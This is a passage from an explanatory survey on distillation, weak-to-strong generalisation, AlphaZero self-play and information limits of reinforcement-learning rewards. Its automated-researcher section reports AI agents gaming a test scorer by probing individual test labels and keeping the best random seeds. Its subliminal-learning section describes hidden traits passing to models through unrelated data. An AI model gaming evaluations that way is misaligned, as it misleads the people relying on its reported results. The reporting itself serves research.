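*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the method that most later work follows. The teacher first learns from labelled examples. Given an image of a handwritten digit, for example, it then returns a probability for each of the ten digits. The student learns to reproduce all ten probabilities, usually with a small extra term in the loss for matching the correct label.

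A label that names one of ten equally likely digits carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The teacher's list of probabilities can carry more, because it also records how much the image resembles each wrong answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a rubbish lorry, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student that sees only the label "BMW" learns nothing about lorries or carrots from it.

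These differences are hard to learn from when the probabilities are tiny. For a certain handwritten 2, the teacher might assign a probability of one in a million to a 3 and one in a billion to a 7, and neither affects the loss much. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature during training, which makes the probabilities more equal. At a temperature of 20, and ignoring the other seven digits, the probabilities in this example become 54% for the 2, 27% for the 3 and 19% for the 7. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

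In a test on handwritten digits, a large network trained on images shifted by up to two pixels in any direction made 67 errors. A smaller student network made 146 errors after training on unshifted images and their labels, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The student thus gained much of the benefit of the shifted images without training on any.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test. Most of its errors came from a single number in the network that made "3" too unlikely as an answer, and after they raised that number it got 98.6% of the 3s right. They chose the adjustment using test results, which gave the student some information about the answers, but one number can't describe the shape of a 3. The student learned the shape from the probabilities of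 being a 3 that the teacher gave to other digits. It could therefore recognise a digit missing from its own training images, though the teacher had already learned to do so from real 3s.

### Students with the same design as their teacher

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it has no advantage in size or design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained networks on labelled photographs, then trained new networks with different random starting weights to match the first networks' output probabilities. They tested mostly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network misclassified.

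| Parameters | Teacher | Student | Student, with wrong answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 |

Every student did better than its teacher, and the smallest student almost matched a teacher eight times its size. The students trained only on their teachers' probabilities, and adding the correct labels made the results slightly worse.

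The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, where three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Chance also affects the size of the gain. When Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student of the smallest teacher from different random weights, its error was 17.61%, which was still an improvement on the teacher but only half as large as the first student's.

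Two small language models also improved, but only when they trained on the actual next words as well as the teacher's probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because the language teachers were far from predicting their training text perfectly, whereas image teachers generally get every training photograph right, so their outputs already include the correct labels.

The teacher's probabilities gave the student no new information about the world, because by the data-processing inequality they contain no more than the photographs and labels did. The teacher had not made full use of that information. The student scores higher than the teacher, but it does not outperform the people who labelled the photographs, because the researchers grade both networks against those people's labels.

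### Smoothing out noise

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain the gain as a form of regularisation, which means anything that discourages a learner from fitting accidental details of its data. They analyse a simpler problem, fitting a curve to noisy points with a penalty for roughness. The curve is a sum of components that range from smooth to jagged, and fitting keeps only a fraction of each one:

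fraction kept = d / (c + d)

Here d is larger for smoother components, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation fits a new curve to the old curve's values, so it applies such a fraction again.

Suppose c is 0.1 and three components, from smoothest to most jagged, have a d of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary training keeps 91%, 50% and 9% of them, and one round of self-distillation leaves 83%, 25% and 0.8%. If the noise is mostly in the jagged components, the student loses nearly all of it and little of the real pattern. A stronger penalty in ordinary training would separate the noise from the pattern less well. Raising c to 0.3 also cuts the middle component to 25%, but it keeps less of the smooth one (77%) and more of the jagged one (3%).

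Too many rounds of self-distillation do harm. With c fixed at 0.1, ten rounds would leave only 35% of even the smoothest component. In the full analysis c changes from round to round, but Mobahi and colleagues similarly find that a few rounds can reduce the fitting of noise, while further rounds make the curve too simple for the data until it collapses to zero.

Networks seem to follow a similar course, although Furlanello and colleagues tried only a few generations of students. For a network with 6.3 million parameters, the error fell from 17.61% in the first generation to 17.22% in the second and 16.59% in the third. For one with 16.1 million, it fell from 16.62% to 16.44%, then rose to 16.72%. They describe the gains as inconsistent and say that improvement levels off after a few generations.

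The last column of the table also suggests that part of the gain depends little on what the teacher knows about similar classes. For these students, Furlanello and colleagues left the teacher's highest probability in place but shuffled the others among the remaining classes, so a photograph of a lorry might have been given a higher probability of being a carrot than a bus. The students still outperformed their teachers, keeping between about a quarter and three-fifths of the original gain. Less certain targets may help by themselves. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) similarly attributes the gains over several generations to teachers' predictions becoming less certain and more varied.

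### Combining what different runs found

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer another explanation, which depends on the data having what they call a multi-view structure. For example, a network might recognise a car by its wheels or by its headlights, and its random starting weights determine which feature it learns. Most photographs show both, so a network that learns only about wheels gets nearly all its training photographs right and can memorise the exceptions. It then fails on a new photograph that shows only headlights.

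Allen-Zhu and Li prove that self-distillation helps a simple two-layer network on data of this kind. A single network has an error rate of about 0.5μ, where μ depends on the data, and a self-distilled student has at most 0.26μ. These rates make sense if μ is the share of photographs that show only one of two features. A network that has learned one feature at random fails on half of those photographs. A student has two chances to learn the feature shown, one from its own starting weights and one from its teacher's probabilities, so it fails on only a quarter of them. Averaging enough separately trained networks gives an error rate of at most 0.01μ, because almost every feature has been learned by at least one of them.

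The accuracies in their experiments follow the same order. On CIFAR-100, a single network of one type classified 71.7% of photographs correctly, and a self-distilled student 73.1%. Averaging the outputs of ten networks gave 76.9%, and a single student trained from all ten reached 73.7%. Training ten networks jointly as one large network gave only 68.9%, so size does not explain the average's higher accuracy.

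Regularisation does not seem to be the whole explanation for the gains from self-distillation. If it were, self-distillation should also help models that learn only how to weight fixed features, since the theory of Mobahi and colleagues covers them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested nine such models on CIFAR-10, and self-distillation gave a better result in only three. They used a demanding standard, comparing each student with the best of ten ordinary models, but networks that learn their own features showed a much clearer benefit.

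Both explanations may well be partly right. Regularisation can explain the gains that survive shuffling, and combining features can explain why separately trained networks help each other so much. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) adds that averaging a teacher with its successive students works less well than averaging separately trained networks, as one would expect if each student inherits many of its teacher's features and so contributes fewer new ones.

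### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied teachers that were much less capable than their students. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems that surpass them, so they used a small model in place of the people.

They fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave the "strong ceiling". Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

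PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the strong ceiling. The measure is unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher gets 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

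Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much compute in pre-training as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the size of the gain varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
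| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Using models of intermediate size, each of which labels data for the next |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 0.1, and hardly ever above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences |

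The change for yes-or-no questions replaces part of the teacher's label with the student's own answer. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 20%, but the student strongly favours "yes". Burns and colleagues gave the student's answer a weight of up to 75%. At that weight, the target for "yes" becomes 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the change raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly lowered the results of smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

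### Why the student does not copy every mistake

With unlimited examples, a student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. Its accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

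Students copied fewer mistakes when the mistakes were hard to predict. In one test, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, and the students averaged out the errors much as a vote does. In another, the student could reproduce the errors exactly, and it hardly improved on its teacher. When they added the teacher's answer to the text of every question, which made copying trivial, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

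In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to do so. Apparently the right answers were easier for them to learn than a small model's particular errors. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers, because language models train on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

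Theorists have proved that a student must outperform its teacher under certain conditions. In their geometric picture, each way of answering the questions is a point, and the ways the student can easily learn form a region with no dents or holes. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the teacher. If the correct answers lie inside the region and the teacher's lie outside it, the student ends up closer to the correct answers than the teacher. When error and disagreement are measured as squared distances, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the disagreement between them. For example, if the teacher's error is 25 and the two differ by 9, the student's error is at most 16. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this result to the divergence between predicted probabilities.

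### Did the student already have the ability?

The proof assumes that the student can already reach the correct answers easily, an ability that comes from pre-training. This assumption leads to the main objection to treating weak-to-strong generalisation as learning beyond the signal. GPT-4's pre-training data probably included many science questions like those in the test, so it may have used the weak labels only to identify the task. Burns and colleagues largely accept this. They say that the weak teacher only needs to draw out what the student already knows, not teach it new abilities.

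Several of their results support that reading. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. When the researchers fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on those and on somewhat harder ones, but not on puzzles rated 2000 or above.

A student can outperform its teacher even if it did not see the answers during pre-training. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for a student that had trained only on unlabelled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of 0.42. The student had already learned from unlabelled images which photographs resemble each other,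 and AlexNet's labels, though often wrong, were accurate enough to name the groups. In a similar test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened.

Weak-to-strong students therefore score higher than the teachers that labelled their data. But the labels were only part of their training signal, which also included pre-training text written by people. The experiments do not show that the students outperformed those people or produced anything people could not.

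### Automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate this research in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (reported in Import AI, April 2026). They gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that could run experiments and share their findings. The weak teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

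One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows that a weak teacher may need to contribute very little. It searches the student's internal activity for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies are swapped. This search uses no labels, so it cannot determine which end of the direction means "better". The method uses the majority of the weak labels to decide, which takes only one bit of information, although it also uses the labels in later steps. Another method, with a PGR of 0.62, estimates each example's epiplexity from how far its loss falls during training. It then moves the labels of the lowest-scoring 40% of examples closer to a probability of 50%, which makes them less certain, and trains the student on all the examples.

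The 0.97 figure probably overstates what the agents achieved, because they could submit answers to the test scorer as often as they liked and learn about the correct answers from the scores. Some agents tried many random starting weights and kept the best, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The best method carried over to separate tests on mathematics and programming. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. If the result holds up, the agents succeeded where people had failed, though only two people had tried, for a week.

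### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn something from its teacher's output that a human reader would never find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. They told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. Then they fine-tuned another model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The second model produced replies such as "Purrfect!" and sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

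Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same weights. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the common starting point by a small change in its weights, Δ. Its outputs on some set of inputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each weight affects each output. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

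Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its table J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only small changes and does not predict how strong the effect will be. It also does not strictly apply to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt.

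The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added numbers instead of all the weights. Some of the clearest results came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in an open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in an open Gemma model.

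The student in these experiments shows a trait that nobody could point to in its training data, but its teacher already had that trait. The numbers contained information, in Shannon's sense, about the teacher's liking for cats, because the instruction changed the probability of each number. How much of that information can be used depends on who receives it. The lists are meaningless to a person, but a model that shares the teacher's starting weights can learn the trait from them. A student may therefore still acquire a trait after a developer removes every mention of it from the teacher's output.

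## Where does the skill of a self-play system come from?

In self-distillation, each network learns only from the one before it, and the gains fade after a few rounds. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, also learned from its own play, but it kept improving until it beat a champion program in each game. Its network learned from a search that applied the rules of the game, so the search was always somewhat stronger than the network alone.

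### AlphaZero's training loop

The program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) uses a network that takes in a position and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network's weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

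To choose a move, the program simulates 800 lines of play from the current position. At each step, a simulation favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, which goes into the average for each move that led there. The search returns π, the share of simulations that went to each move. The program picks a move at random in proportion to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends with a result z of 1, 0 or −1.

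Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the estimated value towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search. The third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games.

### Why the search can teach the network

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of only 5%, but the sacrifice forces checkmate three moves later. Some simulations will try it anyway, because the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When they reach checkmate, the rules score it as a certain win, regardless of the network's estimate. If 600 of the 800 simulations explore the sacrifice, its π is 75%, and training raises the network's 5% towards that figure. In similar positions, the network will then give such a sacrifice a higher probability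 from the start, which leaves more simulations for looking further ahead.

The search also helps when it stops before the end of the game, because it averages many of the network's estimates. If 100 estimates have independent errors of about 0.2, their average has an error of about 0.02. In practice the errors cancel less, because a network tends to make similar errors on similar positions. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side plays its best move, so its result depends on the estimate for a single position. Silver and colleagues point out that this passes the largest errors up to the final decision, and they suggest that AlphaZero can combine a neural network with search because it averages the estimates.

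If the network overvalues a whole class of positions, the search will overvalue them too. When games from those positions keep ending in losses, training on the results lowers the network's estimates, and the next search will use the corrected values.

### Counting the bits

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Each game ends in a win, draw or loss, which carries at most 1.58 bits on average, so all the results carry at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. The true figure is lower because the results were not equally likely. If 90% of games were draws and the rest were split evenly between wins and losses, each result would carry 0.57 bits on average.

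Nine megabytes is about as much text as fifteen novels, so the results could in principle convey a lot about chess. But the count does not show how much of AlphaZero's skill came from the results. The network also learned from the move probabilities produced by its search, in 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. The count excludes these probabilities because the program calculated them from the rules and the network.

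Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, all 44 million results together contain almost no information, far less than 9 megabytes, because the rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed determine every game. A different seed would presumably have led to different games but a player of similar strength.

This second count shows that nobody had to supply a grandmaster's knowledge, since the rules already implied it. But it leaves out the computation needed to obtain that knowledge. Training took about 3.5 trillion simulations, if an average game lasted 100 moves, counting both sides. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The results were still new information to a network that could not predict them.

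The developers supplied some things besides the rules. They matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, set the amount of random exploration according to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. AlphaZero also reused most of the settings of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, whose search had been tuned for Go. None of this describes good play in chess. As with Ashby's chess player, the designers specified what counts as winning, and the results of the games determined which ways of playing were kept.

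### Did AlphaZero learn anything new to people?

The first version of AlphaGo started from databases of human games, as *Learning to Play* recounts, while AlphaGo Zero used only self-play. AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Against the shogi program Elmo it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, and against the chess program Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programs had been stronger than any person for years, so AlphaZero's chess was superhuman.

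A program may be strong only because it calculates more, so strength alone does not show that it has new ideas. But AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have chosen and judged positions much better. The comparison is rough because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware.

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already known to human players. During training, it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although its training included no human games.

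Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play the search chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

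They then filtered the candidates. A useful concept should be teachable, so they took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct each concept more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

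Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four undisclosed concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
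| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the black king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move instead.

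The evidence is encouraging but thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their breakdown of the thirteen concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even then, a gain of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance. Its cause is less clear, because no grandmaster studied a random selection of AlphaZero's moves for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible. Answers were also scored as correct when they matched AlphaZero's choice, so the study measured agreement with the program rather than better results in games.

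### What self-play depends on

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so its search never simulated an impossible position. It also had a reliable result at the end of every game, which clever play could not falsify.

A self-play system plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, even as it improves. This makes the results informative. If two players each win half their games, with no draws, each result carries 1 bit of information. If one of them wins 99% of the games, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who played only against Stockfish would lose every game and learn nothing from the results.

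Playing only against copies also leaves gaps in a program's skill. Amateurs have beaten Go programs that were far stronger than any professional by steering the game into unusual patterns, in which the programs treated a large, endangered group of their own stones as safe. The rules determine the right reply in these positions, as in any other, but a program can't learn it from self-play if its games never reach them.

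### Language models that set their own tasks

In chess, the opponent supplies the problems, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) one language model writes programming puzzles and also solves them. In one kind of puzzle, the model is given a program and an input and has to predict the output. In another, it is given the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. In a third, it has to write the program from input-output examples and a short description. The Python interpreter runs every program to get the right answer and check the model's. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

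The model's reward for setting a puzzle depends on how often it then solves it. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so it is 0.5 for a puzzle solved half the time and 0.875 for one solved once in eight attempts. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the model can barely solve, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Each attempt at such a puzzle is less informative, because a verdict of right or wrong carries 0.54 bits at a success rate of one eighth, compared with 1 bit at one half.

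Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected examples, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the training tasks were all in code. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2.

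The paper calls this training with "zero data", but the base model had already learned from a huge collection of human text and code. Qwen's own instruction-trained model of the same size scored 46.7, so more ordinary training also achieves about two-thirds of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained 3.2 points from the same procedure, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems.

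Other systems use different checkers. *SPIRAL* (2025) has language models play zero-sum games, where the rules decide the winner, as in chess. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write optimisation problems together with code that calls specialised software to solve them. The model then has to reconstruct the mathematics from the description in words. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on an external search environment, where the model can find facts that its weights may lack. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE takes both its questions and its reference answers from documents.

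R-Zero treats the model's most frequent answer to each mathematics question as correct, with no outside checker. When that answer is wrong, training will reinforce the mistake.

### Where the loops stall

Many of these systems improve quickly and then stop. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results and notes that Absolute Zero tends to drift towards trivial puzzles, such as programs that return their input, while R-Zero and Dr. Zero peak early and then decline. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which systems normally collapsed unless something controlled which examples entered the training set and tied the rewards to reality.

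Running a puzzle in Python can confirm that it has a definite answer, but not whether solving it would teach the model anything. The rewards in Absolute Zero may even favour trivial puzzles, because a puzzle that is too easy gets no reward, while an invalid one is penalised. A model that rarely writes good puzzles may therefore score higher by writing easy but valid ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that a self-play loop can keep improving only if each round's tasks contain more learnable information than the last, which they measure by epiplexity. Tasks that are too easy contain little structure the model has not already learned, and tasks that are too hard are effectively noise to it. The solver's reward is not enough to show progress, because it also rises when the tasks drift towards easier ones.

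In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had three models write puzzles and measured the puzzles' epiplexity, or learnable information, for solvers of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models wrote puzzles with more of it, and puzzles that asked for a program had much more than the other two kinds. As the solvers grew, epiplexity rose and then fell. The researchers think the largest solvers memorised the puzzles instead of learning their structure. Another possibility is that these solvers had little left to learn from the puzzles.

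In the other experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model went through nine rounds of Absolute Zero's training. The table gives the results for each kind of puzzle, with epiplexity in thousands of bits.

| The model has to find | Solver's reward, first and last round | Epiplexity in rounds 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The program | −0.30, −0.15 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
| The input | 0.15, 0.94 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
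| The output | −0.04, 0.32 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

The solver's reward rose for every kind of puzzle, but epiplexity did not rise steadily. The reward for setting puzzles that asked for an input fell from −0.15 to −0.46, although Liu and colleagues write that rewards increased throughout. They interpret the swings in epiplexity as evidence that the loop was unstable.

The swings may come partly from how epiplexity was measured. In each row, it jumps between a low level and a high one, with almost no values in between. To estimate it, the researchers trained a network on the puzzles for several passes and used the pass that gave the shortest total code. The estimate grows as the network fits its training puzzles more closely, so choosing a later pass could raise it sharply even if the puzzles had hardly changed. The table also has no scores on independent tests, so it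 cannot show whether the model did better in rounds with high epiplexity.

Liu and colleagues propose three remedies. The parts of the system that set and check tasks should improve along with the solver, the model should get more parameters or more reasoning time as the tasks become richer, and the system should look for outside information suited to what it cannot yet do. They argue for these remedies but did not build a system that uses them. They also acknowledge that epiplexity is a new and little-tested measure.

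The paper calls all three designs necessary, but AlphaZero became superhuman without two of them. Its network stayed the same size, every search in training used 800 simulations, and it used no outside information except the rules. It does fit the first design, since its opponent improved whenever it did. Chess also differs from puzzle-writing because both players are trying to win. A stronger player sets harder problems for its opponent simply by playing better moves, whereas a model that gets better at solving Python puzzles does not automatically write better ones.

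## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacked?

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics or programming, the model usually learns only from its own attempts at a fixed set of problems. Some researchers therefore argue that this training adds no abilities and only makes the model give its best existing answers more often. Others report models that learned to solve problems they had failed to solve in over a hundred attempts.

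### What a right-or-wrong reward can convey

The information in a pass/fail reward depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves a problem half the time, each reward carries 1 bit. At a success rate of 10%, a reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08. If the model never succeeds, the reward is known in advance and carries no information.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update for that attempt. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If all eight fail, as happens in about 92% of groups when the success rate is 1%, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues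 (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the reward on the problems where it most needs to improve.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) used a count of bits to predict how small a change to a model could be. Reinforcement learning receives at most one bit for an attempt of thousands of tokens, about a thousand times less information per token than supervised training on written solutions. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. At its smallest setting, LoRA adds about 3 million trainable numbers to this model, which should be more than enough to store those bits. Training only those numbers gave the same accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. By contrast, in supervised training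 on large datasets, learning slowed when a small LoRA reached its capacity.

Morris and colleagues went much further, training only 13 numbers while the model's original weights stayed frozen. Each number scales a fixed random pattern of changes that acts along the strongest directions in those weights. On the school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 numbers and 95% with 120, while supervised training reached 83% and 84%. They suggest that supervised training makes the model store the accidental wording of a written solution along with its useful steps. Another possible reason is that the solutions were not in the model's own style, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if the model trained on its own outputs.

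The small updates also worked on harder mathematics. Training just 13 numbers raised the average score across six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2%, so the small update achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

An update of 26 bytes cannot contain the answers to 7,500 problems, so the model did not improve by memorising them during reinforcement learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of update because a change that takes few bits to describe can encode little about the quirks of its training problems. Other search methods also become practical when an update consists of so few numbers. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) searches for those numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new setting to try.

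None of this rules out memorisation during pre-training. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may only have changed the model's style, perhaps by making its answers longer. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

### Objections to counting bits

The blog article *sft v rl* (2025) collects posts by several researchers who question the one-bit count. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a success expected once in a million attempts should change a model more than one expected once in ten. He is right about the single success, since the first carries about 20 bits and the second 3.3. But the average information per attempt already accounts for these rare successes. A million attempts at the harder problem carry only about 21 bits in total, because each failure conveys almost no information.

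Susan Zhang objected that the limit comes from giving one verdict at the end of an attempt, and that rewards for individual steps could carry more information. Richer feedback can greatly raise the limit. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written feedback could carry up to 17,600 bits. That figure counts every possible sequence of tokens, including nonsense, so a sensible comment carries much less.

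A third objection is that some bits are more relevant to a task than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, argues that pre-training provides many bits about the next token but few that bear on completing a given task, while the few bits a reward provides are all relevant to it. This could explain why reinforcement learning sometimes produces large gains in as few as ten steps.

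The essay also says that reinforcement learning works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, and attributes the difference to noise from predicting every token. This explanation is doubtful. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that, for a simple planning task with rewards of 1 and 0, the two methods have the same loss if the successful attempts are freshly generated. Any advantage must then come from something else, such as using newer attempts or making wrong ones less likely, as GRPO does.

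Even on the essay's account, the shortage of bits limits reinforcement learning to changes that are small relative to what the base model can already do. A reward can improve a skill that sometimes works, but it could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict texts that resemble the behaviour they want, until it succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful. AlphaZero could learn from rewards despite starting from random weights because it played an equally weak opponent and so won some games from the beginning.

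The number of bits in the rewards limits how much a model can learn from them, but not how much its score can rise. If a model already has two methods for solving equations and uses the worse one half the time, a single bit could be enough to specify the better one. Always using that method might then improve its score on thousands of problems.

### Measuring success over many attempts

To find out whether training added an ability, researchers need to know whether the base model could already solve a problem occasionally. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

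pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

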